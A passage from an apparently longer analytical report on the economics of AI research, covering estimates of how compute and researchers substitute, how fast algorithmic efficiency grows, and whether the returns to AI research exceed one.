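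### Research capital in the American economy

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated σ for all American research from 1968 to 2019. They measured output by patent applications and labour by hours worked in science, engineering and related professions. They calculated the stock of research capital, which includes laboratories and instruments as well as computers, by adding each year's investment and subtracting 15 percent a year for depreciation. They then fitted a CES function together with the equation for how spending should divide between capital and labour.

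Their preferred estimates are 0.79 (standard error 0.02) and 0.76 (standard error 0.06), both significantly below 1. But these come from versions of the model that let the productivity of research capital rise and fall in a wave over the decades. Simpler versions gave estimates from 0.74 to 2.53, though they fitted the data much less well. The standard errors don't include this uncertainty about which version is right.

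Growiec and colleagues use the result to reinterpret the slowdown in research productivity. They find that researchers became about 1.1 percent more productive each year, so effective labour grew faster than effective capital. They attribute the slowdown to a shortage of the better equipment needed to find new ideas, rather than to ideas themselves becoming harder to find. If they are right, anyone who counts only researchers when estimating research productivity will wrongly conclude that ideas are becoming harder to find.

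For AI, a σ of 0.7 to 0.8 would cap research effort at between 5 and 16 times today's level, if compute and researchers have equal weights. But the ratio of research capital to labour in their data only about doubled in half a century, a far smaller change than giving a laboratory a thousand times the labour and the same chips. One training run can also replace another more easily than a telescope can replace a microscope.

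### Prices and very large changes

These estimates all assume that prices reflect what each input adds to research. A gap between the two biases the estimate of σ only if it changes over time, because the regression's constant absorbs a fixed gap. If compute rents fell tenfold and use rose 400-fold, the implied σ would be 2.6. But if chips were so scarce by the end of the period that their value to laboratories fell only fivefold, the same rise in use would imply a σ of 3.7.

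Another difficulty is that a new technique that lets researchers make better use of chips could raise both their pay and their compute, which would look like substitution in the regression. Whitfill and Wu tried to avoid this problem by using only the part of pay that follows wages for skilled workers in the same area. This barely changed their results. In the second model, though, the statistical link between local wages and relative prices falls just short of the usual threshold for a reliable instrument.

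Davidson objects to extrapolating any such estimate over several orders of magnitude. Most of these estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and most measure what happens within a year or so. Over longer periods, σ tends to be closer to 1. Charles Jones has suggested that firms gradually invent methods that suit whichever input has become abundant. Davidson argues that a laboratory with a million fast AI researchers might make that adjustment in weeks, in which case the long-run value would apply.

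The history of AI also counts against a low σ for total compute. With σ at 0.7, a 10,000-fold rise in compute per researcher should shrink compute's share of the research budget from one half to about 2 percent. Yet by every estimate, compute made up at least 40 percent of OpenAI's 2024 budget. The bottleneck argument is therefore stronger when it is based on near-frontier experiments, which have not become abundant in the same way.

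### Better experiments

Even this version assumes that the number of useful experiments depends on the number of chips. Davidson points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. But if the laboratory also uses the better algorithms in its largest training run, the frontier advances too and E/T stays the same. It could instead keep its frontier capability fixed for a while, train models of that capability with less and less compute, and use the freed compute for experiments.

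He also argues that the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, because training runs have grown much faster than the supply of AI chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a single company can raise its budget to keep running as many experiments as before, even as the world total falls.

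The parameter x may matter more than either point. Whitfill and Wu treat it as fixed, but part of a researcher's skill is finding small experiments that predict the results of large ones. If better researchers can raise x from 1,000 to 10,000, they can run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured something close to this in *TasteVal*. They gave human experts and AI models eight AI research problems and let them propose experiments. The same coding agent implemented every proposal, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the results. The experiments ran on a single H100 chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. The best human attempt at each problem served as the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to reaching in about 17 hours a score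 that the baseline reaches in 40 hours.

A multiplier of this kind belongs next to E in the CES function, where it increases the scarce input and so raises the ceiling. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, a multiplier of 2.3 raises the ceiling from 5 to nearly 12. Adding more researchers of the same quality can't do that. Davidson similarly points out that economists' estimates come from firms that hired more workers, with no data on workers who became much smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee.

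The TasteVal result is narrow in scope, however. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback, and experiments run one at a time on a chip are little evidence of how to use a large cluster. They also did not test whether the findings hold in a frontier training run. Models have improved much faster in how quickly they reach the experts' level than in how far they exceed it. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months.

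### Other functions

The CES function may be the wrong model, because it treats research as a single process in which the scarcer input holds back progress. Davidson thinks of research as several routes to the same goal, such as new architectures, better training data, and software that lets a model use tools. Each route has its own σ, and a laboratory short of compute will choose the routes that need the least of it. On this view, a bottleneck holds back research only if it blocks every route.

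The function is also symmetrical, so the same σ that caps the gains from extra researchers caps those from extra compute. But the two might differ: more compute might always help, because researchers can run larger experiments, while more thinking about a fixed set of experiments might eventually stop helping. A function with this asymmetry would allow a compute bottleneck without implying that extra chips eventually stop helping.

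The model also leaves out time. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for one experiment before designing the next. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a function in which the current level of software limits how much extra effort can achieve at once. This function doesn't imply infinite progress in five minutes, but it is harder to estimate.

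Davidson puts σ between 0.83 and 1. This is an informed guess, based on conversations with AI researchers and his judgement that a ceiling below 10 is implausible. He thinks the choice of σ within this range matters little until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In the first table, though, a thousandfold rise in labour already gives 10 times the effort at σ = 0.83 and 32 times at σ = 1. A forecaster who expects labour to outgrow compute by that much should show results for both values and for 0.7.

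### Proposed tests

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Random assignment would remove the problems with prices and causation, because how promising a team is would no longer affect how many chips it gets. Since this would be expensive, they suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour, though the result would apply to people only as far as the AI systems work like them.

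Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how many times as much progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. If σ is 1, the product of the first two answers should equal the third. The third should be larger than that product if the inputs are complements, and smaller if they are substitutes.

Managers can't guess the effect of doubling the number of researchers precisely enough to determine σ. If doubling both inputs doubles progress and the weights are equal, doubling the researchers alone would multiply progress by 1.33 when σ is 0.5, 1.41 when σ is 1 and 1.46 when σ is 2. With ten times the researchers, the range would be wider, from 1.8 to 4.3, but few managers have ever seen such a change.

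To test the disagreement over experiment size, Ho and Whitfill also propose developing algorithms on small training runs and checking whether the gains survive in large ones. If they usually do, compute is less of a bottleneck than the near-frontier model implies. Checking this at the frontier takes a frontier training run, which only a handful of companies can afford. Experiments with teams also have to last long enough for the teams to change how they work. A team that gets ten times the labour for a month will mostly work as before, so its results will reflect the short-run σ even if the long-run value is much higher.

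## Why gains from algorithms and from compute are hard to separate

Forecasters can count chips and staff, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency, A, from how much training compute models need. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, which means A grew about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates range from 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things. Nearly all of them also depend on the assumption that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which now looks wrong.

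### Effective compute

Most estimates assume that a model's capability depends on the product of algorithmic efficiency, A, and training compute, T, which forecasters call effective compute. Under this assumption, tripling A raises capability exactly as much as tripling T. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 operations in 2023 scores as well as a model built with 2021 methods would have with 10^25 operations. Its effective compute, in 2021 terms, is 10^25, so A rose tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

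Calculated this way, A is a residual like Solow's, so it includes better training data and any mistakes in the compute figures. Those mistakes can be large, because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used.

### From threefold to tenfold a year

The usual benchmark is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It uses more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to fit an equation that predicts a model's loss (its error in predicting text) from its number of parameters, amount of training data and year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so A grew about threefold a year. The 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to growth between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. These figures cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

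*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* includes the later stages of training by using METR's time horizon as the measure of capability. Let ε be the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute when algorithms stay the same. The horizon then grows at a rate of ε · (g_A + g_T), which gives

g_A = g_h / ε − g_T

where g_h is the growth rate of the time horizon. The paper estimates ε at about 0.45 from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of models that come in several sizes but share the same methods. A horizon that doubles every seven months has a logarithmic growth rate of 1.19 a year, and training compute that grows fourfold has a rate of 1.39. The formula then gives 1.19 / 0.454 − 1.39 = 1.23, or 3.4-fold growth in A, close to the paper's own figure of 3.5-fold. The result is sensitive to ε: a value of 0.40 would give 4.9-fold growth and a value of 0.50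 would give 2.7-fold. The paper's 95 percent interval runs from 2-fold to 37-fold.

Anson Ho, lead author on the 2024 paper, has since raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), his best guess for the whole training process is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He includes reasoning models, which on some tests improved performance as much as about ten times the pretraining compute would. He also had newer estimates to draw on, including those from a method he and his colleagues developed for combining benchmarks. It gives sixfold growth in its main version, tenfold when individual models are compared directly, and twentyfold with a different regression.

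Direct comparisons between models give especially erratic estimates of efficiency gains. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would grow more than 200 million-fold (5^12) a year. Estimates also depend on the capability level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy in image classification halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 percent accuracy halved every 0.7 months.

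The highest estimates describe how fast other models catch up with a capability that already exists. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute. Developers can often build such a model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the compute. That looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency if one counts only the small model's compute, but it doesn't help anyone train a model better than the larger one.

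Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that all laboratories have the same algorithms in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If laboratories with better algorithms use less data, the regression will underestimate the effect of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. The exponent on data is about 0.37 in experiments with fixed algorithms, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' regression. Because the estimated rate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, the rate could be nine times too high, in which case the threefold benchmark would fall to growth of about 13 percent a year.

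Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the two exponents could differ for other reasons. The bias can also go in the opposite direction if the laboratories with the best algorithms also have the most data. In simulations with true progress of 45 percent a year, estimates ranged from 16.5 to 93 percent when data and algorithms were moderately correlated.

### Gains that grow with scale

If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two models have broadly similar designs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the source of such gains by rebuilding older designs and retraining them.

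Gundlach and colleagues started with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. No single replacement doubled the compute required. They also compared the full Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers displaced after 2017. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, brings the total efficiency gain to about 76 times. Ho and colleagues' estimated rate of algorithmic progress implies a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

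Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The part of the loss above the minimum that no model can get below scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. To match the Transformer's loss, an LSTM therefore needs compute that grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or 1.39. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its efficiency advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4, even without any new inventions. A Transformer with mostly 2017 components had nearly the same exponent as the modern one, so the later components add little to this effect.

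A change in how laboratories scale their models had a similar effect. Early guidance led them to build models with too many parameters for the amount of training data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that parameters and data should grow together. This correction saves little compute for small models, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it reduced the compute needed for models at 2023 scale by a factor of 3.7.

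At about 10^22 operations, the extrapolated gain from algorithms since 2012 is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 percent of that gain on a log scale. At 10^16 operations, the gain is only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. These figures come from the latest version of the paper, but Cunningham and colleagues cite it for growth of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

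Measured growth in algorithmic efficiency also depends on which older design is used as the baseline. If laboratories train the same kind of modern Transformer with more compute every year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year. But it stays twice as efficient as a simpler Transformer whose loss falls at the same rate, so measured growth against that baseline is zero.

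The difference in slopes is well supported within the range of the experiments, where the fitted curves match the data closely. The gain at the frontier is much less certain, because the LSTM runs stopped at roughly 10^17 operations, five orders of magnitude below the frontier. Changing the difference in slopes by up to 25 percent in either direction gives a total gain between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, or between 1.8-fold and 2.6-fold a year. Few people have tried to train LSTMs at large scale, so better settings might also narrow the gap.

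Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than these figures imply. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain from "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers in which that gain grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 operations in one and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce the success, but nobody has measured how much.

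### If training compute stopped growing

An appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper replaces the usual equation, capability = A · T, with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) · T

Under this equation, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In the following example, both inputs grow at first, and then training compute stops growing at 1,000 while research continues (the units are arbitrary).

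| Stage | A | T | A · T | min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both have grown tenfold | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Only A has grown | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Only A has grown again | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The equations agree while A is no greater than T, so historical data from that period cannot show which one is right. Progress continues for a while even after compute stops growing, but capability then stalls at T², or 1,000,000 here, however good the algorithms become. A sudden leap in algorithms from automated research would hit the same limit.

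Real algorithms are less extreme, since even small Transformers beat LSTMs. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest, in reply to their own example, that laboratories may have found methods that work best at large scale because their compute was growing. They had little reason to look for a method that helps only in runs larger than they could carry out, and they couldn't have tested it. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that get more out of runs of a fixed size, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change.

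Gundlach and colleagues' experiments can't rule this out. They tested components that became standard as the field scaled up, so the slow gains they found at small scale don't show what well-funded laboratories could achieve at that scale if they tried. Ho thinks large improvements at fixed compute are probably hard to find, because otherwise someone would have found them already. This argument is weaker for a period when the richest laboratories could buy more chips instead. He also notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is the more likely explanation.

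### Better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025) that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains left after accounting for compute, because much of that improvement comes from better training data. Developers used to train on largely unprocessed web pages, but they now filter the pages, choose the mixture of sources and generate synthetic text to teach models particular skills.

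In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Patel and Han tested the claim. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published method for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest data did, and the newest method made it 3.7 times as efficient as the oldest method did.

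Patel and Han describe the gains from data and methods as mostly independent, because adding the two effects together explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. But the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to about 44-fold, whereas using the newest data and method together improved efficiency only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The separate gains overstate the combined gain, as in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

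Better data may also matter less at the frontier than in these experiments. Poor text uses up a small model's limited capacity, but a large model can learn from almost any text, and aggressive filtering leaves it with too little training data. Forethought cites a paper which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. If so, part of the gain from better data shrinks with scale while the gain from better designs grows, and the ratio of 12 to 3.7 is weak evidence about frontier models. The experiments also leave out the expert-written data that companies buy and the tasks they build for reinforcement learning.

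### What this does to growth accounting

If capability depends on the product of algorithmic efficiency A and compute T, the logarithmic growth rates of A and T add up to the growth of effective compute, regardless of which grew first. But if an algorithm's value depends on scale, the order affects how much of the growth is attributed to each.

In Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers depends on how much compute a laboratory uses. Suppose a laboratory makes this switch and also raises its training compute from 10^16 to 10^22 operations. If it switches first, the switch is equivalent to multiplying its compute by about 15. If it scales up first, the switch is equivalent to multiplying its compute by about 3,200. The laboratory ends up with the same model either way, but the switch accounts for 12 percent of the progress, measured in logarithms,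 when it comes first and 37 percent when it comes second. Both percentages are correct. Much of the gain came from having the new design and the extra compute together, so no set of fixed weights can divide it between them.

The problem also affects estimates of the return to research, r, because forecasters calculate r from the growth of A. The table shows how r would change if a forecaster replaced the threefold benchmark with another estimate but kept the same figure for effort.

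| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly growth in A | r relative to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | All training | 3.5-fold | 1.2 |
| Ho, 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 60-fold | 3.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 frontier | Pretraining, mostly model design | 2.1-fold | 0.7 |
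| Gundlach and colleagues, 10^16 operations | Pretraining, mostly model design | 1.3-fold | 0.2 |
| Patel and Han, 10^19 operations | Pretraining data and methods | 1.57-fold | 0.4 |

Even a perfectly measured A could give the wrong r. If part of A's growth came from running existing methods on more compute, dividing all of that growth by research effort wrongly attributes the gains from compute to researchers.

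The difficulty of separating the two sources of gains matters little if training compute keeps growing at its past rate, because the total gain is the same however it is divided between algorithms and compute. If compute growth slows, it matters a great deal, because the forecaster then has to lower the growth of A as well as the growth of T. The historical record gives little guidance on how much to lower them, since the two rose together.

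## Whether AI ideas are getting harder to find

In his 2020 master's dissertation, Tamay Besiroglu applied Bloom and colleagues' test to machine learning by comparing progress on 93 benchmarks with the number of researchers in each field. In computer vision, the number of researchers rose about tenfold but progress didn't speed up, so improvement per researcher fell.

According to What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, he measured research effort by counting everyone who had published on a topic in Web of Science or on the preprint server arXiv. Fifty-six of his measures of progress came from computer vision. He then used a statistical model to estimate research productivity and found the same pattern in language processing and in machine learning on graphs.

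The essay also answers the objection that progress is naturally linear. Growth models assume that fixed real resources produce a fixed number of new ideas. But researchers' equipment improves along with the economy, and under reasonable assumptions this improvement is enough to keep the growth rate steady. AI researchers' computers improved faster than most fields' equipment, and the field still needed ten times as many people. If Besiroglu had counted compute as well as authors, measured effort would have grown faster and measured productivity would have fallen further.

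### What the benchmark's units do to the result

Suppose accuracy on a benchmark rises from 80 to 90 percent over three years and from 90 to 95 percent over the next three, with ten times as many researchers in the later period. Accuracy grew by 12.5 percent and then by 5.6 percent, so growth per researcher fell about 22-fold. If we instead measure output as the inverse of the error rate, it doubled in both periods, and growth per researcher fell tenfold. The fall disappears only with a measure that makes the later gain at least ten times as large as the earlier one. Besiroglu's finding that productivity fell is therefore fairly safe, but the size of the fall depends heavily on the measure used.

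The return to research, r, is even more sensitive to units. Suppose the error rate halves whenever research effort rises tenfold. If output is the inverse of the error rate, r is log 2 / log 10, or about 0.3. Suppose also that the error rate is proportional to compute to the power −0.1, as in some scaling laws. Halving it without better algorithms then takes about 1,000 times the compute (2^10), so a forecaster who measures output by the compute that better algorithms save gets an r of about 3 from the same progress.

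In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) suggest choosing the unit in which exponentially growing inputs should eventually produce exponentially growing output. This rule can be used to choose between a quantity and its logarithm, but not between a quantity and its tenth power, because if one of those grows exponentially, so does the other.

### An estimate from computer chess

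Erdil and colleagues made the most detailed estimates of r for software. The simplest method divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of effort, which is correct on a balanced growth path. With more data, one can use the solution of the idea production function between two dates:

A₂^(1−φ) − A₁^(1−φ) = (1−φ) · θ · ∫ R^λ dt

The left side is how far technology has moved, and the integral adds up research effort over the period, discounted by λ for duplication. There are three unknowns (θ, λ and φ), and each pair of successive dates supplies one equation, so the method needs at least four observations of A, and more if progress is noisy. Erdil and colleagues add random variation to the equation and look for the parameter values that make the observed history most likely.

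Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers record how much each version gains in Elo, the rating system for chess players, and how much Elo the engine gains from extra computing time. Together these give algorithmic efficiency: a gain of 99 Elo points is worth a doubling of computing speed. For effort, Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests that Fishtest, the project's testing platform, completed each day. (Tests are experiments, so this input is closer to experimental compute than to researchers.)

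From 255 data points between 2013 and 2024, they estimate λ at 0.39 and φ at 0.52, which gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4, because efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent. The simple method fails here because Stockfish was far from balanced growth. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only 19 percent. Rearranging the formula for how growth rates adjust shows the size of the error:

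g_A / g_R = r − (growth rate of g_A) / ((1−φ) · g_R)

The ratio of growth rates overstates r when progress is slowing and understates it when progress is speeding up. At Stockfish's average growth rates, the fitted model implies that g_A was falling by about 17 percent a year, which accounts for the whole gap between the fitted r of 0.83 and the ratio of 2.4.

The estimate of λ has some independent support, since it is close to the 0.42 to 0.47 that Besiroglu and colleagues found when they compared computer-vision teams. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the whole economy, also uses the Stockfish value of about 0.4, but multiplies it by 0.35 because doubling a research budget doesn't double the labour it buys. The result is 0.14, so doubling the budget speeds up software progress by only about 10 percent.

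### Other software fields

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average growth rate of efficiency over several years. They measured effort by counting the authors who published in each field. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best solution under a set of linear constraints. In reinforcement learning, efficiency refers to how much experience a system needs, not how much compute.

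| Field | Growth in efficiency | Ratio of growth rates | Estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 55% a year, 2013 to 2024 | 2.4 | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Doubled every 9 months, 2012 to 2022 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Doubled every 11 months, 2015 to 2019 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Doubled every 2 years, 1997 to 2018 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
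| Linear programming | Doubled every 6.3 years, 1998 to 2018 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Forecasters care whether r is above 1 because, in the simplest models of fully automated research, this determines whether progress speeds up or fades. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that its medians for the last four fields exceed 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, repeats this and treats the evidence as inconclusive. The point about significance doesn't fit SAT solvers, whose whole range lies above 1. But Erdil and colleagues inferred the growth rate for SAT solvers from a paper whose abstract says that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, assuming that hardware had doubled every two years.

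A single growth rate can't determine three parameters, so the rest must come from assumptions. Before using any data, Erdil and colleagues gave r a 90 percent range of 0.03 to 38. One observation narrowed this to between 0.82 and 2.42 for computer vision. Much of that precision comes from their assumption that growth is typically close to balanced. For computer vision and reinforcement learning, their estimates are within 5 percent of the simple ratio of growth rates. That ratio was almost three times too high in chess, the only field where they could check it against a detailed history.

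A long data series is little help in estimating λ and φ separately if research inputs and outputs rise together. Bloom and colleagues' data on American productivity cover 67 years, but research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, so the data are about as informative as three independent observations. With these data, Erdil and colleagues couldn't reject the hypothesis that research effort had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). They could reject the equivalent hypothesis for the chess engine Stockfish (p = 0.004), mainly because testing and efficiency rose at different times.

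### Inputs that the estimates leave out

The choice of which researchers to count affects r as much as the statistics do. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks). Their figures imply that this group grew about 1.9-fold a year. New fields start small and grow fast, so a narrow count usually gives a lower r. If the relevant researchers were a broader group that grew by only 30 percent a year, the ratio would be 3.5 instead of 1.45.

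Leaving out compute has the opposite effect. Training compute for milestone AI models grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2022. If experimental compute in computer vision grew as fast and has a weight of 0.35, in line with the comparison of vision teams, then research effort grew about 2.5-fold a year and the ratio falls from 1.45 to 1.03. The 1.03 is the return to raising researchers and compute together. If compute stays fixed and only the number of researchers grows, the return is lower, at 0.65 × 1.03, or about 0.67.

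Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely on newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill. The central values for three fields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, but only one of the three 90 percent ranges lies entirely above 1. These estimates also use the number of authors to measure labour, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that fast-growing compute probably biases them upward. They also mention reasons for a higher value, such as that most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining and better tools for models to work with.

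### The calculation for frontier AI

Nobody has published a Stockfish-style history for language models. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use the simple ratio. They take threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency from Ho and colleagues, and threefold growth for both staff and experimental compute, which gives

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

The estimate of r assumes that staff and chips grow at the same rate, so it doesn't depend on how the two are weighted. But the efficiency figure describes pretraining from 2012 to 2023, while the figures for staff and chips mostly describe the years since 2022. If research effort grew more slowly in the earlier period, r was above 1.

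They also assume that the inference compute used for research was too small to matter. That was reasonable for the years the efficiency estimate covers, but it no longer is. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If this took inference from 0.1 to 10 percent of research spending, its average weight was about 5 percent. Multiplying that weight by the natural logarithm of 100, then doubling the result to cover a full year, gives 0.46. Adding this to the growth rate of effort would raise it from threefold to about 4.5-fold a year.

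The table shows r for different combinations of growth in efficiency and effort. The 2.5-fold efficiency figure is for the frontier and comes from Gundlach and colleagues, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The tenfold figure is Ho's estimate for the whole training process. Twofold growth in effort is plausible if research staff grew more slowly than total headcount.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Effort grows 2-fold | Effort grows 3-fold | Effort grows 4.5-fold |
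|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

An r of 1 is a reasonable central guess, but these figures can't establish whether the true value is above or below 1. All of them are higher than the r for the American economy, which is about a third, and lower than the r for computer chips, which is about 5.

### Larger teams and longer reference lists

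Economists have also looked for signs of a growing "burden of knowledge". As a field accumulates results, newcomers have more to learn before they can add anything, so they specialise and work in larger teams. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks for these signs in 5,186 papers from long-standing AI journals and conferences up to 2023, and in 1,422 prominent preprints. Team sizes and reference lists grew in both groups, but faster among the preprints.

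This is weak evidence. Comparable studies of mathematics and economics looked only at researchers' first papers and checked whether researchers were publishing them at older ages. The post does neither, so its trends could come from senior researchers with wide networks. A commenter suggested that students now have to produce more papers and share the work to keep up, and the post's author conceded that the original wording was too strong. Another explanation, specific to AI, is that training a large model takes many engineers, regardless of how much each has to read.

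Growing teams do affect the estimates of r that use author counts. If papers now credit engineers and occasional helpers whom earlier papers left out, the number of authors has grown faster than the labour that goes into papers, and r is higher than those estimates suggest.

### Crowding after breakthroughs

In the idea production function, the difficulty of discovery depends on the ideas that remain, and the only thing included about researchers is how many there are. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, they argue that the difficulty also depends on how widely researchers spread their attention.

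For each year they collected the ten most distinctive keywords from every abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few make up nearly all the uses. It stayed flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after the Transformer appeared in 2017. Researchers also moved. Of 918,862 switches between AI, systems and theory, 53.8 percent ended in AI. (The other 46.2 percent include everyone who left AI, so this figure alone guarantees a net gain of only about 8 percent of switches. But AI did gain more people than it lost in every year.)

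Lu and colleagues tracked ideas over time by treating each noun as one idea. A noun counts as established once it appears in at least ten papers in two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without that status. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and again after the Transformer, but declined after each jump. The number of active ideas rose towards a higher ceiling after each breakthrough and later dropped below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. Lu and colleagues see the start of another drop since language models took off in 2022, but say the period is too short to be sure.

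Nouns are a crude proxy for ideas. When a field settles on a method that works, its vocabulary can shrink while its models keep improving. Since 2022, some of the shared vocabulary may also come from researchers using the same chatbots to write. But the narrowing of attention began in 2017, so chatbots can't explain its start. Lu and colleagues also have no measure of how capable the resulting systems were, so they can't say how much the narrowing reduced capabilities.

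If they are right, a surge of researchers into one approach lowers the return to adding more, and the next breakthrough partly restores it. Stockfish had such a breakthrough in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network and efficiency jumped. When Erdil and colleagues fitted their model only to the years before the jump, it implied that such leaps were almost impossible. Data from a period without a breakthrough can make ideas look harder to find than they are over a longer period, and data that end just after a breakthrough can make them look easier to find.

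### Which premises hold for AI

If AI efficiency keeps growing threefold a year while research effort triples, research productivity, which Bloom and colleagues define as growth per unit of effort, falls by two thirds every year, compared with about 7 percent a year in chip research. But this number mostly reflects how fast companies are hiring and buying chips, because when output grows at a steady rate, research productivity falls by the same factor that effort rises. φ is better evidence. In Stockfish it is 0.52, about seven standard errors below 1, and for frontier AI it would be 0.6 if λ is 0.4 and r is 1. At either value, each advance makes the next absolute gain easier, but AI ideas are still getting harder to find in the sense that a fixed research effort produces a falling percentage growth rate.

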